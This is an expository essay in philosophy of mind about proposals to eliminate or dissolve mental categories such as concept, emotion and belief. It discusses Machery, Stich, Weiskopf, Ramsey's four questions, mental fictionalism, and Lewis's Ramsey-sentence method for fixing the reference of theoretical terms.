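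However, the words "in a sense" encourage people to look for two senses, and Machery admits that there is no clear evidence about what people would say without them. His test is also questionable, because people often hold conflicting opinions about a single friend without having two friends in mind.

### Scientific eliminativism

Machery argues that if the heterogeneity hypothesis is right, concepts are not a natural kind. People store prototypes, exemplars and theories in long-term memory and use all of them in higher thinking, but Machery says psychologists already use these features to identify something as a concept. To show that concepts are a natural kind, psychologists would have to discover further properties that concepts share, and he thinks there are few.

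In his view, there is a presumption against a term that fails to pick out a natural kind, but scientists should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of keeping it before they drop it. He calls this position scientific eliminativism. Without the word "concept", he thinks, psychologists would stop asking whether concepts are prototypes or exemplars, and would ask instead when people use each and what happens when the two give conflicting answers. Finding an exemplar effect would no longer count against prototypes, because both could exist. Psychologists who needed a general term could still speak of "bodies of knowledge used in higher cognition".

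That phrase is a definition of "concept", so Machery gives up the word more completely than the category. He also has little evidence that the word has held back research, and has admitted the claim is partly speculative. The experiments he relies on come from decades of work by psychologists who thought they were studying concepts.

Machery distinguishes his argument from arguments that there are no beliefs because nothing satisfies the definition of "belief". He thinks such arguments cannot succeed because they depend on controversial assumptions about how words refer. Readers can still confuse the two. *Review of Machery, 'Doing Without Concepts'* first describes him as arguing "that concepts do not exist", but then quotes a passage from the book in which he accepts that "concept" picks out a class of entities and objects only that the class is not a natural kind.

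### Stich's case against belief

In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stephen Stich gave two main reasons for doubting that belief has a place in a mature science of the mind. One concerns how we sort beliefs by content. When we say someone believes that it will rain, Stich argued, we are comparing her state with the state that would lead us to say "It will rain" ourselves. The two states can be more or less similar, and which similarities matter depends on the situation.

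Stich described an elderly woman, Mrs T, whose memory was failing. When people asked her what had happened to President McKinley, she answered that he was assassinated, but she could not say whether he was dead. She said what someone with the ordinary belief would say, but could not draw the ordinary inferences from it, and there seems to be no further fact that would settle whether she believed he had been assassinated. Stich thought that young children and people with very unfamiliar outlooks raise the same problem. He proposed that cognitive scientists should classify mental states by their form and their causal relations to other states, not by their content.

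This is a proposal for reclassification by Ramsey's standard. Mrs T has some state that makes her answer as she does, and Stich's cognitive scientists would study that state. But they would not group it with other people's states as beliefs about McKinley's assassination, much as botanists study the plants we call weeds without classifying them as weeds.

Stich's other reason concerns a role we expect beliefs to play. We assume that the same state leads a person to say "The shop is shut" and to stay at home. Some experiments seemed to show that what people say and what they do can have separate sources.

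One of these was an experiment by Michael Storms and Richard Nisbett (1970) on students who had trouble falling asleep. Storms and Nisbett gave two groups pills with no active ingredient, telling one group that the pills would cause alertness, a faster heartbeat and other signs of arousal, and the other that the pills would relax them. A control group took no pills. The students who expected arousal reported falling asleep 28 per cent faster than on nights without the pills. Those who expected to relax reported taking 42 per cent longer, and the control group's reported times did not change.

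Storms and Nisbett proposed that insomniacs lie awake partly because they worry about being awake. A student who could blame the pill for his racing heart had less to worry about, while one who was still restless after a relaxing pill concluded he must be in a very bad state. But when the experimenters asked why their sleep had changed, the students talked about exams or trouble with a girlfriend and denied having thought about the pills in this way. If the explanation is right, one set of states was affecting their sleep and another was producing what they said about it.

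Later researchers had trouble repeating the result. Kellogg and Baron (1975) found the opposite, that people tended to respond as the pill's description suggested. Bootzin, Herman and Nicassio (1976) also found this ordinary effect of suggestion. Brockner and Swap (1983) recovered the original pattern only among people who were especially inclined to self-reflection. Given these mixed results, it would be unwise to base any large conclusion about the mind on the original experiment.

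Even a solid result would not have been enough to show that beliefs don't exist. People have always known that they can be wrong about their own motives, and a student who wrongly blames an exam may just have a false belief about why he slept badly. Stich's conclusion depended on a stronger claim, that the mind contains two largely independent systems, one producing speech and the other guiding the rest of behaviour. He was inclined to say that if this were true, there would be no such things as beliefs, because no state would both produce speech and guide other behaviour.

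Psychologists might instead describe the same discovery by saying that there are two kinds of belief, one that people express and one that they act on, and that "belief" is like "jade". This description seems better if each kind of state still represents the world as being a certain way and still causes something. Stich's description is better if a state must be both expressed and acted on to count as a belief. We cannot choose between the two descriptions from the experiments alone, because the experiments would establish only how the mind is organised.

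### How uniform must a scientific kind be?

Many critics accept much of the evidence for different kinds but reject what Griffiths and Machery infer from it. Weiskopf (2010), in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, agrees that concepts include prototypes, exemplars and causal models, and would add several other types. But he thinks concepts form a functional kind, as most categories in psychology do. In his view, concepts are united by their role in the system that makes reasoning, planning and language possible.

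Weiskopf argues that Machery misses something when he complains that this role is merely a definition. Nobody could have known in advance that creatures like us need a separate conceptual system. We discovered this when behaviourists failed to explain human thought without one and some roboticists failed to do without one in machines. Creatures with concepts can think about things they are not currently perceiving, bring together information from different areas, and combine concepts into new thoughts without fixed limit. These generalisations apply to conceptual thinkers in general, whether they use a prototype or a theory.

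Weiskopf also points out that the visual system may have its own prototypes, which, unlike conceptual prototypes, do not combine freely with other representations. A psychologist who had only the word "prototype" could not state this difference. Machery can say "prototype used in higher cognition", but then he draws the same line as Weiskopf. His definition still relies on a distinction between higher and lower thinking, which Weiskopf suspects is really a distinction between thinking with and without concepts.

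Machery accepts that concepts are a functional kind, but he denies that this is enough to justify keeping the category, because scientists have no use for most functional categories. A functional category is worth keeping if many generalisations are true of its members, or if naming it is useful and causes no trouble. He doubts that researchers who study animal minds would gain much by asking which species have concepts. He thinks they would do better to ask which species have prototypes and how each species uses them.

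This is a reasonable standard, but Weiskopf's examples partly meet it. People can combine thoughts freely, which is an important fact about them, and this ability does not seem specific to prototypes or theories. Machery himself thinks that when people combine concepts, a single process draws on prototypes, exemplars and theories together, which looks like a generalisation about how all three work.

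In *Concepts*, Khalidi (2023) questions whether Machery's three kinds are all kinds of concept. On his view, concepts are functional kinds that we identify partly by their history and partly by what they enable a thinker to distinguish and infer. He associates prototypes mainly with automatic processing rather than deliberate reasoning. If he is right, some of the experiments may have shown what people do quickly when they use a concept, but not what the concept is. Much of the apparent heterogeneity would then come from researchers answering different questions under the same name.

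In *Are concepts a natural kind?*, Löhr (2023) also thinks Machery has divided the mind in the wrong way. Machery separates bodies of information mainly by their type of content and by the processes that use them. Löhr proposes looking at how memory connects pieces of information, since this determines when a person retrieves them. He argues that prototypes, exemplars and theories do not differ in this respect once we take deliberate thought into account. He also rejects the assumption that concepts contain only what comes to mind by default. Which similarities count therefore depends on what psychologists are trying to explain, and two psychologists could agree about all the experiments and still disagree about how many kinds there are.

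A shared mathematical form would not show that prototypes, exemplars and theories are one kind. All three can take the form of graphical models, which represent variables and the relations between them as a network. Machery replies that differential equations appear in models of predators and prey, nerve impulses and money, and no one supposes that these are one kind of process.

A broad category can also be scientifically useful even if it contains narrower ones. Gold and lead differ in many ways, but both are metals, and chemists can make many generalisations about metals. No particular number of shared generalisations makes a class a natural kind. Machery agrees that there is no sharp boundary, but points out that black still differs from white even though there are greys between them. He thinks the class of concepts clearly supports few generalisations, while Weiskopf would say it supports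 many more.

A more worrying objection is that the argument would eliminate too many categories. Memory covers remembering a telephone number for a few seconds, remembering a wedding and remembering how to ride a bicycle. Inference covers everything from a quick guess to a proof. Representations, algorithms and nutrients are just as varied. Machery answers that he doesn't drop a word only because it fails to pick out a natural kind. Psychologists keep trying to construct a general theory of concepts, which he regards as wasted effort. They don't try to construct a general theory of representations, so the word "representation" does no comparable harm.

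This reply protects "representation" but works less well for "memory", since psychologists do construct general theories of memory. Machery thinks psychologists have already divided memory successfully. His critics disagree, and cite researchers who have concluded that the division between short-term and long-term memory is artificial because the same mechanisms operate in both. If that is right, psychologists can also go wrong by dividing a category too soon.

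The argument also counts against some of Machery's own terms. He says that people have several categorisation processes and several induction processes, which work in different ways. Yet he keeps using "categorisation" and "induction" as general terms, because he needs them to say what the different processes all do. These are functional categories without a common mechanism. If they are acceptable, a defender of "concept" can argue that it is acceptable for the same reason. It is also not obvious where the division should stop. Some evidence suggests that the brain stores information about concrete and abstract things in different formats, so prototypes and theories might each divide again.

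Hochstein objects to the idea that a science should have a single best way of classifying its subject. Griffiths allows that different sciences may need different categories, but treats psychology and neuroscience as having one set of aims. Hochstein replies that even within one science, researchers predict, explain, diagnose, teach and design, and may need different categories for each. Physicists treat water as a collection of molecules when they study diffusion, and as a continuous fluid when they study its flow through pipes. They would be foolish to give up the fluid model just because they know water consists of molecules. Hochstein claims only that a category's failure to match the underlying mechanisms is not a sufficient reason to drop it, which leaves open whether "emotion" and "concept" will survive.

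"Fluid" is a better example of a useful mixed category than water, because it groups substances with very different structures and still supports precise laws. The water example shows that one substance can need two descriptions, which is a slightly different point. "Fluid" also shows what is right in the premise that science should classify by what supports generalisation, since physicists keep the category because it supports generalisations, although these are not about molecules.

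Machery can accept much of this, since he tells scientists to weigh the benefits and drawbacks before they drop a word. But the right choice may then depend on the research. A neuroscientist tracing how the brain responds to a looming object may have no use for "emotion", while a psychologist studying whether people drive worse when they are upset may need that category.

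## Tests for telling elimination from dissolution

Churchland and Machery both want psychologists to give up a familiar word, so other writers sometimes cite them for the same view. *In defence of biodiversity* cites both as examples of eliminating a general concept. In *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, Ramsey argues that this is a mistake. He thinks Griffiths, Machery and others want to eliminate only a category, which in his view is altogether different from denying that the things in it exist.

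### Why dissolution is not a mild form of elimination

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey denies that dissolution is a weaker version of elimination, and logic supports him. A claim entails any weaker version of itself. For example, if there are no animals in the house, there are no cats in the house. But the claim that there are no emotions does not entail Griffiths's view that emotions exist and fall into three groups. The two cannot both be true, so anyone convinced that there are no emotions would have to reject Griffiths's view.

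Supporters of both views usually recommend that scientists stop using the word. We could call anyone who recommends this an eliminativist, and Tümkaya would accept something similar, since he thinks eliminative materialism was always mainly about method. Ramsey objects that reductionists sometimes drop words too, as doctors did with "consumption". If that counted as eliminativism, we would again be confusing elimination with reduction, a confusion Lycan and Pappas tried to clear up.

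Ramsey also finds the label ironic, because Griffiths and Machery complain that psychologists put very different things under one name, yet they do the same with their own view and Churchland's. The shared name can mislead people about what follows from their arguments, though the irony doesn't count against anything they say about emotions or concepts. When chemists eliminated phlogiston, they had to give up every explanation that mentioned it. If psychologists eliminated fear in that sense, they would have to conclude that nobody had ever run away out of fear, and nothing like that follows from Griffiths's argument. Machery is less open to the criticism, because he distinguishes his "scientific eliminativism" from the claim that there are no beliefs.

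### Four questions

Ramsey's contrast suggests four questions to ask about any proposal to give up a mental category:

1. Has the word ever applied to anything?
2. Have people ever spoken truly when they used it to say that such a thing was present?
3. Does the newer theory include the things the word applied to, under one new name or several?
4. If everything people put in the category turned out to work in the same way, would the critic's objection disappear?

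Someone who answers no to all four questions is proposing elimination, while someone who answers yes to all four and expects several new names is proposing dissolution.

People can point at something real while using a word that does not apply to it, as with Zeus's thunderbolts. They can also say something true with an empty word, as in "There are no demons". Joyce, in *Psychological fictionalism, and the threat of fictionalist suicide*, notes that someone who rejects vital force can still agree that Pasteur designed experiments to test for it. The question about speaking truly therefore applies only to statements that commit the speaker to the thing's existence.

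It is also not enough for the newer theory to cover the same events. Neurologists have a theory of seizures, but seizures were only the supposed effects of demons.

The last question replaces a more obvious one: whether the critic objects to something's existence or to its classification. That question is easy to get wrong because a critic can restate any complaint about classification as a denial that some kind exists. Griffiths does this when he says there is no such thing as emotion. But he would lose his reason for breaking up the category if fear, guilt and rage all turned out to depend on one mechanism. Finding a single cause for all seizures, by contrast, would not weaken the case against demons.

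### Demon, caloric, consumption, weed, emotion, belief

Demons are the easy case because "A demon is shaking him" has been false every time anyone has said it, and no later theory includes demons under another name.

Tümkaya reports that Ramsey lists caloric alongside demons and celestial spheres as something that turned out not to exist. Chemists of the late eighteenth century thought caloric was a fluid that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones. There is no such fluid, so "Caloric flowed from the poker into the water" seems false. But energy did pass from the poker to the water, and physicists still calculate how much by multiplying a body's mass by its specific heat and its change in temperature. One could argue that modern physics includes caloric under the name "heat".

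The usual reason for saying that caloric was eliminated is that it was supposed to be a substance that nobody could create or destroy, whereas friction produces heat for as long as the rubbing continues. This seems a good reason, but the case is closer than that of demons. If "caloric" had simply meant whatever passes from hot bodies to cold ones, many old statements about it would have been true. Stich came to doubt that theories of reference could settle such cases.

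"Keats died of consumption" is true, and doctors now say that he died of tuberculosis. Since "consumption" has a single successor in this case, this is neither elimination nor dissolution. Other cases are less clear, because some patients called consumptive presumably had other lung diseases. If "consumption" meant the disease we call tuberculosis, doctors misdiagnosed these patients. If it meant any disease that wasted the body and attacked the lungs, the diagnosis was correct, but the category covered several diseases that doctors later separated.

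The answers point to dissolution in the case of weeds, since botanists classify the same plants under many different species. If all weeds had turned out to belong to one family, botanists might have found a use for the word. The answer still depends on the science, because an agronomist who wants to know what competes with a crop has good reason to study weeds as a group.

Emotion is mostly like this. People are often right when they say that someone is afraid, and psychologists who accepted Griffiths's view would still study the state the person is in. The cases Griffiths treats as socially sustained pretences are harder to classify. If a man who goes on a rampage after losing his job is only following a social pattern, then nothing has overwhelmed him, and neighbours who say he was overwhelmed by anger are wrong. Griffiths may therefore be dissolving the category of emotion while eliminating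 one of the things people put in it.

For belief, the answers depend on what makes a state a belief. If a belief must be a separate cause, and memory works like Network A, then no statement that Clouseau believed the hotel was closed has ever been true. On Egan's less demanding account, many such statements may be true.

The fourth question helps separate two arguments. Suppose psychologists found that everyone who sincerely says "It will rain" is in the same type of state, with the same effects on what they infer and do. Stich would have less reason to complain that we group beliefs by vague similarities of content. But if that state was not a separate cause in anyone, the objection that Ramsey, Stich and Garon raised in 1990 would remain. Ramsey accordingly denies in the Stanford Encyclopedia that Stich's 1983 argument is truly eliminativist. He adds that if the states in Stich's new classification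 had causal roles similar to those we give beliefs, we might even regard folk psychology as at least partly vindicated.

### Degrees of difference and numbers of kinds

According to Tümkaya, Ramsey accepts that revision, reduction and elimination can form a continuum. That is plausible, since caloric seems to fall between light, which was reduced, and demons, which were eliminated. But the continuum concerns how closely anything real matches the old concept, whereas dissolution depends on how many kinds the real instances fall into. A close match does not guarantee a single kind. Every piece of jade fits the jeweller's concept, although jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Belief may be a difficult case partly because it is uncertain both how closely anything real matches the concept and whether the instances form a single kind.

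Finding several kinds could lead to elimination if the concept's definition requires a single thing. Some psychologists, for example, define general intelligence as a single factor that contributes to performance on every mental test. Perhaps there is no such factor, and people who do well on one test tend to do well on others only because the tests draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities. Nothing would then fit the definition, however clever some people are. The concept of jade evidently had no such requirement, since nobody concluded that there was no jade when mineralogists found that it was two minerals. To argue from heterogeneity to non-existence, an eliminativist has to show that the concept in question is more like general intelligence than like jade.

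### Things and talk about things

Irvine and Sprevak (2018), in *Eliminativism about consciousness*, instead distinguish entity eliminativists, who say that certain things do not exist, from discourse eliminativists, who say that scientists should stop talking and thinking in terms of them. A person can hold either view without the other. Irvine and Sprevak illustrate this with an invented microscopic creature, the ding dong. A biologist might deny that ding dongs exist but find the concept useful for grouping other organisms. Another might think that they exist but want to drop the concept because research on them is leading nowhere. The physicist Ernst Mach denied that atoms existed but wanted physicists to keep using the idea because it helped them make predictions.

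Entity eliminativism and discourse eliminativism need different arguments. An entity eliminativist about beliefs, for example, has to agree with her opponents about what a belief would be, because otherwise they are only using the word in different ways. Then she has to show that there are none. A discourse eliminativist has to show that talking about beliefs causes problems, perhaps by producing disputes that nobody can resolve. He also has to offer something better, since scientists rarely give up a way of talking without an alternative.

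Irvine and Sprevak define "discourse eliminativism" much more broadly than the Stanford Encyclopedia, which treats it as another name for what Ramsey calls dissolution. Under their definition, a biologist who wants colleagues to stop discussing ding dongs because there aren't any is a discourse eliminativist, even though she is not dividing ding dongs into kinds. They also mention behaviourists who accepted that conscious experience exists but thought it had no place in science. A psychologist who avoids the subject because private experience is hard to verify need not think that it comes in several kinds.

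Their distinction is still useful because it separates two questions that people often confuse: whether a category has any instances, and whether scientists should keep the word for it.

| | There are instances | There are no instances |
|---|---|---|
| **Scientists should keep the word** | Realism | Instrumentalism or fictionalism |
| **Scientists should drop the word** | Dissolution | Elimination |

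Instrumentalists, in the sense used here, deny that something exists but think scientists should keep talking about it because doing so is useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes dissolution as the exact converse, since dissolvers accept that something exists but think scientists have practical reasons to stop using the category.

Several views do not fit the table neatly. The behaviourists who accepted conscious experience belong in the same cell as dissolution, as do the doctors who replaced "consumption" with "tuberculosis", so we still have to ask why someone wants to drop a word. Joyce points out that Dennett, whom philosophers often call an instrumentalist about belief, thinks beliefs exist as abstractions rather than events in the brain. That puts him in the same cell as realists who think beliefs are brain states, although they disagree about what beliefs are.

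Krzysztof Posłajko's view is even harder to place. According to the commentary *The Folk Are Doing Fine (But the Philosophers Are in Trouble)*, he argued in a 2024 book that beliefs exist but that we should not consider them real. The table treats existence as a single question, so it would need another column to fit a view that separates existing from being real.

### Keeping the words as a useful fiction

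Mental fictionalists, who think that talk of beliefs is something like make-believe, have to explain how pretending could tell us anything. In *Fictionalism and the folk*, Toon borrows an answer from the philosopher Kendall Walton. If someone asks where the town of Crotone is, we can say that it is on the arch of the Italian boot. We are only pretending that Italy is a boot, but we have made a genuine claim about Crotone, and the listener now knows where to look on the map.

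Toon thinks talk of beliefs works the same way. When Ruth says "John believes that planes can fly", she pretends that there is a particular state inside John's head. In doing so, she genuinely claims that he is in some condition that makes this pretence appropriate. In Toon's version of Sellars's story, Jones gives his neighbours a game, rather than a theory, for describing one another.

We can say where Crotone is without comparing Italy to a boot, but Toon doubts that we can always describe mental states without a similar pretence. Someone who wants to go to Madrid might run to catch a plane, take a ferry and then a train if he is afraid of flying, or just look wistfully at travel brochures if he cannot afford the trip. These actions may have nothing in common except that, in each case, it is appropriate to pretend that the person has a certain desire inside him. Toon thinks this is why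 behaviourists failed to translate talk of desires into talk of behaviour.

If Toon is right, whether Ruth spoke truly depends on whether we judge her sentence literally or judge what she asserts by using it. The sentence literally describes an inner state that might not exist, but what she asserts could still be true. An eliminativist who shows that the sentence is literally false has therefore not shown that Ruth was mistaken about John.

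Joyce distinguishes two versions of fictionalism. Hermeneutic fictionalists say that people already use mental words without committing themselves to the existence of mental states, a view Toon tentatively takes. Revolutionary fictionalists think that people have been asserting falsehoods, and propose that we keep using the sentences without asserting them.

Parent (2024), in *Ontology After Folk Psychology; or, Why Eliminativists Should Be Mental Fictionalists*, develops a revolutionary version of mental fictionalism. We can accept that Santa Claus wears a red suit if we mean that he does according to folklore. Parent suggests that an eliminativist could likewise accept "Some actions are caused by beliefs and desires" by reading it as "According to our psychological folklore, some actions are caused by beliefs and desires". The eliminativist would use this reading only where mental words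 are practically indispensable, and elsewhere could use the words in their ordinary sense and say that there are no beliefs.

Parent's version fits the upper right cell of the table well, because he asks whether neuroscientists should use mental words in this way. Toon is mainly interested in everyday talk, which he thinks is legitimate whatever scientists discover inside people's heads. His fictionalism is therefore compatible with beliefs existing.

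Drayson (2021) says in *What we talk about when we talk about mental states* that fictionalism is a claim about how certain talk works, and that a fictionalist can be agnostic about whether the things talked about exist. She also thinks fictionalists need more than an argument that beliefs don't exist. If there are none, people who talk about beliefs may simply be wrong, and it takes a further argument to show that they are, or should be, pretending.

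A familiar objection is that fictionalists cannot explain their view without mentioning make-believe or imagination, which are themselves mental states. In *Fictionalism and intentionality*, Toon calls this "cognitive collapse" and argues that fictionalists can avoid it. Parent replies for the eliminativist by redefining affirming a sentence as being disposed to utter it in the sort of conditions that explain why people keep using it. This definition doesn't mention beliefs, but critics could reasonably ask whether it captures everything we mean by affirming something.

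### Two ways to reject representations

Eliminativists can also differ in how they argue, most clearly in disputes about mental representations, which are inner states that stand for something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin doubt that natural science could ever explain how a brain state comes to have content. They conclude that most of the inner states people commonly treat as representations have no content. Their argument is *a priori* in that it relies largely on what content would have to be.

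Anthony Chemero's approach is more empirical. He treats an agent and its surroundings as a single coupled system and tries to explain how the agent gets around and solves problems without using inner representations. If such explanations succeeded everywhere, we would have *a posteriori* reasons, based on research results, to think that representations don't exist.

Both arguments lead to elimination by the four questions, since either would leave no representations to reclassify. But the empirical argument may succeed only in part. If a robot can cross a room without representations, then crossing a room does not require them. Critics of these theories think that planning is much harder to explain without representations. Researchers who accept only the empirical argument can find out where the notion of representation is useful before deciding whether representations exist, while someone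 who thinks inner content is impossible has no reason to wait.

### Mixed categories and words with several definitions

Critics also say that a mental word covers too much. They may mean that very different things satisfy its one definition, which is heterogeneity, or that people use the word with several definitions. Pluralists about a term accept that it has several definitions and think each is proper for its own field or purpose.

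Gough (2024), in *‘Mind’ and ‘mental’*, complains that people use both words for different phenomena, both across and within fields such as philosophy, psychology, psychiatry and cognitive science. When a psychiatrist calls an illness mental and a cognitive scientist calls recognising a word a mental process, they may not mean the same thing by "mental". Gough would rather give up both terms than keep several definitions. He thinks the terms confuse scientists and the public, which holds back research and adds to the stigma that some vulnerable people face.

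People could give up "mind" without giving up "belief" or "pain". According to *Mental fictionalism and the dangers of Cartesian apologia*, people talked about the states we now call mental long before they had the concept of a mind, and such talk is far more widespread than the concept.

A category can be mixed even if the word for it has one definition. Machery argues that this is true of "concept" because prototypes, exemplars and theories all satisfy the same psychological definition, so agreeing on that definition would not make the category any less mixed.

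Chemists have more than one definition of "acid", and each picks out a useful class. One defines an acid as a substance that gives up protons, and another as a substance that accepts a pair of electrons. Boron trifluoride is an acid only on the second definition, because it has no hydrogen and so cannot give up a proton. Two chemists who disagreed about whether it was an acid could settle the matter by saying which definition they meant, without breaking up a category.

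If a word has several definitions, we have to choose one before asking whether anything fits it, and the answer may differ for each. Horst (1995), in *Eliminativism and the ambiguity of "belief"*, argues that "belief" is ambiguous in this way. He thinks that some of what people call beliefs, including dispositions and the unconscious states Freud described, are theoretical in the sense that makes them candidates for elimination. A psychologist might then show that Freud's unconscious beliefs don't exist without giving us any reason to doubt that a woman who looks out of the window judges that it is raining.

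## Whether theories of reference can settle which has happened

Two of the four questions in Ramsey's contrast are whether a word has ever applied to anything and whether people have spoken truly when using it. Both assume there is a fact about what an old word referred to, even if its users were wrong about a great deal. Theories of reference are accounts of what makes a word pick out one thing and not another, so one might hope that the right theory would settle the case of belief.

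### Descriptions and causal chains

On a descriptive theory, people associate a word with a description, and the word refers to whatever fits that description. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, gives the example of a detective who announces that Jack the Ripper did certain things. The detective claims that somebody did these things and reserves the name for that person. If nobody did anything like them, the name refers to nobody.

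On a causal theory, a word refers to whatever is at the start of the right chain of causes leading to people's use of it. If someone points at a metal and calls it "gold", and other people learn the word from her, they all refer to that metal even if most of what they believe about it is false.

Suppose psychologists discover that human memory works like Network A. On a descriptive theory of reference, if our description of belief includes being a separate cause, there are no beliefs. On a causal theory, "belief" has always referred to whatever in people's heads prompts us to speak of beliefs, so psychologists have discovered what belief is, and it does not divide into separate states.

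In *Troubles with the Natural-Kind Approach to the Debate*, Hensel attributes the causal reasoning to Lycan and Stich, who treat "belief" as a natural-kind term like "gold". People can use such a term successfully while misunderstanding the kind's most important features, so beliefs could exist even if folk psychology were badly wrong. But this reasoning assumes that our use of "belief" traces back to a single kind. If several unrelated sorts of state have prompted our talk of beliefs, the causal theory does not settle which of them, if any, is belief.

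In their simplest forms, neither the descriptive nor the causal theory of reference fits the history of science well. If one false description were enough to make a word refer to nothing, Ptolemy's word for planets would have referred to nothing. If a word referred to whatever caused people to use it, "demon" would refer to seizures, since seizures prompted people to talk about demons. Brown and Papineau, in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, add the qua problem. Someone who points at a shoe and says "that" might mean this shoe, shoes in general or leather, and pointing alone doesn't determine which.

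Lewis preferred descriptions that can mention causes, such as "the metal that led people to start using the word 'gold'". This avoids a choice between descriptive and causal theories of reference, but we still have to decide which parts of a description determine what a term refers to. As Papineau argued in *Theory-Dependent Terms* (1996), whether connectionism threatens the view that beliefs exist depends on that decision.

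### Lewis's method

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, imagines a detective explaining a murder to the guests at a country house. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body, that Y went to the attic at 11:17 and set a time bomb, that X met Z in the billiard room seventeen minutes later, and so on. The guests have never heard of X, Y or Z before, but they come to understand that the names stand for whoever did these things. If they learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did them, and no other three people did, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

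Lewis treats folk psychology as a story of this kind. His method works as follows for a tiny theory with two mental terms, *b* for the belief that it is raining and *d* for the desire to stay dry:

1. Write the theory as one sentence: "Seeing rain tends to cause *b*, and *b* together with *d* tends to cause a person to take an umbrella." Call this T[*b*, *d*].
2. Replace the mental terms with variables, which gives T[*x*, *y*]. The words that remain are ones we already understood, about rain, umbrellas and causes.
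3. Say that something fills the two roles: ∃*x*∃*y* T[*x*, *y*], or "there are an *x* and a *y* such that seeing rain tends to cause *x*, and *x* together with *y* tends to cause a person to take an umbrella". Philosophers call this the Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey, who worked in Cambridge in the 1920s (and not after William Ramsey).
4. Define the mental terms as names for whatever fills the roles: (*b*, *d*) = ι(*x*, *y*) T[*x*, *y*], where ι means "the one and only". Neither definition uses the word "belief" or "desire", so they are not circular.
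5. Find out what fills the roles. If neuroscientists discover that brain states N₁ and N₂ do so, and that no other pair does, it follows that *b* = N₁ and *d* = N₂.

N₁ and N₂ are the realizers of the theory. Lewis argued that once we know what the theory's words mean and that N₁ and N₂ fill the roles it describes, we have no choice but to accept that those words name N₁ and N₂. Many philosophers had thought that scientists choose to accept such identities because they make science simpler.

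To build the real theory, Lewis would collect the platitudes that everyone knows about how mental states relate to perception, behaviour and one another. They need not all be true. With three platitudes P₁, P₂ and P₃, for example, the theory could say only that at least two are true: (P₁ and P₂) or (P₁ and P₃) or (P₂ and P₃). Nor does the fit have to be exact. If Y really went to the attic at 11:37, not at the time the story gives, nobody would conclude that Y did not exist. The names refer to whatever comes nearest to fitting the story, as long as it comes near enough, and they refer to nothing if nothing does.

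It seems to follow that we should speak of elimination when nothing is a near-enough realizer, of reduction when one thing is, and of ambiguity or dissolution when several things are. But Lewis doesn't say how near is near enough, and he thinks some cases have no answer. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Priestley called a gas he had made "dephlogisticated air". In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis supposes that it is indeterminate whether this name refers to oxygen or to nothing. He is confident that folk psychology is in much better shape than the theory of phlogiston.

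Because Lewis defines all the mental terms together, they refer or fail to refer together. If folk psychology as a whole came nowhere near the truth, neither "pain" nor "belief" would refer to anything. Someone who wants to eliminate beliefs but keep pains would first have to divide folk psychology into parts that can fail separately.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose four platitudes define belief and we can weight each by its importance. The weights below are made up to illustrate the method, and nobody has measured real ones.

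| Platitude | Weight | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A belief represents the world as being a certain way | 0.35 | Yes | Yes |
| A belief helps to cause behaviour | 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| A belief changes in response to evidence | 0.20 | Yes | No |
| A belief can act separately from other beliefs | 0.20 | No | No |
| **Total** | **1.00** | **0.80** | **0.60** |

Candidate A could be learned information that is stored in a widely distributed way. Candidate B could be the state that makes a man edge away from a glass floor even though he knows it is safe. This state represents danger and affects his behavior, but no evidence about the strength of the glass changes it.

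Even when the facts about the mind stay the same, whether beliefs exist and which states they are depends on the score a state needs to count as a belief. If it needs 0.9, there are no beliefs. If it needs 0.7, beliefs are A states, and people were wrong to think that beliefs act separately. If it needs only 0.5, both candidates qualify.

The weights matter as much as the threshold. Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought that being a separate cause was central to belief. If we raise its weight to 0.50 and shrink the others in proportion, candidate A scores only 0.50, and a threshold of 0.7 now implies that there are no beliefs. Lewis's method also allows a platitude to be so important that nothing violating it comes close to fitting the theory. He considers giving the reliability of introspection this status, without endorsing the idea. If separateness had that status, neither candidate would be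 a belief at any threshold.

Moreover, "belief" would not be ambiguous at a threshold of 0.5 under Lewis's own rule. The word refers to the nearest candidate that is near enough, and A is nearer than B. It would be ambiguous only if the two were tied or nearly tied.

### Two candidates for one role

Lewis changed his mind about what a term refers to when several candidates fit equally well. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) he held that if several sets of things fit a theory, its terms name nothing. He thought scientists can reasonably hope that only one set will fit, so a theory that several sets fit has failed. In 1972 he compared the terms of such a theory to "the moon of Mars", which names nothing because Mars has two moons. By 1984 he held that a word with two equally good but imperfect candidates refers indeterminately to both, and in *Reduction of Mind* he suggested that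 the word might be ambiguous.

In *Naming the Colours*, Lewis (1997) settled on a compromise for words with more than one candidate referent. The word refers to nothing if the candidates are different enough, and it is indeterminate which of them it refers to if they are similar enough. For cases in between, it is indeterminate whether the word refers to nothing or has an indeterminate referent.

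Lewis therefore gives little support to the idea that finding several realizers amounts to dissolution. On his 1970 view, finding them would have been elimination. On his last view, the more the candidates differ, the stronger the case for saying that the word refers to nothing. Yet Griffiths emphasises how much emotions differ from one another, Machery emphasises the same about concepts, and both still accept that the things they describe exist.

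Dissolvers can accept Lewis's rule about ties because they are describing a different situation. Suppose Mary has two states, A and B, that are candidates for the same role, and we want to know which is her belief that it is raining. Mary's fear of a dog and Tom's guilt about a birthday are not competing candidates in this way. Each is an emotion in its own right, just as both of the minerals called jade are jade. Lewis's method allows for such variety. He noted in 1972 that different neural states might occupy the same role in different species or people, in which case we would make a separate identification for each species or person. His rule about ties is a problem for dissolvers only if "emotion" has to name a single kind that all emotions share.

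Hartry Field proposed a related idea, partial reference, in 1973. His example was Newton's word "mass". Relativity theory has two quantities that Newton might have meant, one that increases with a body's speed and one that stays the same. Newton thought that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, which is exactly true only of the quantity that increases. He also thought that a body has the same mass at any speed, which is true only of the other. Field concluded that "mass" partially referred to each. A sentence containing the word is true if true on both readings, false if false on both, and otherwise neither. "The sun has more mass than the earth" is true on both. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Field's claim with more sweeping doubts about reference, such as whether a foreign word that people use around rabbits refers to rabbits or to parts of rabbits.

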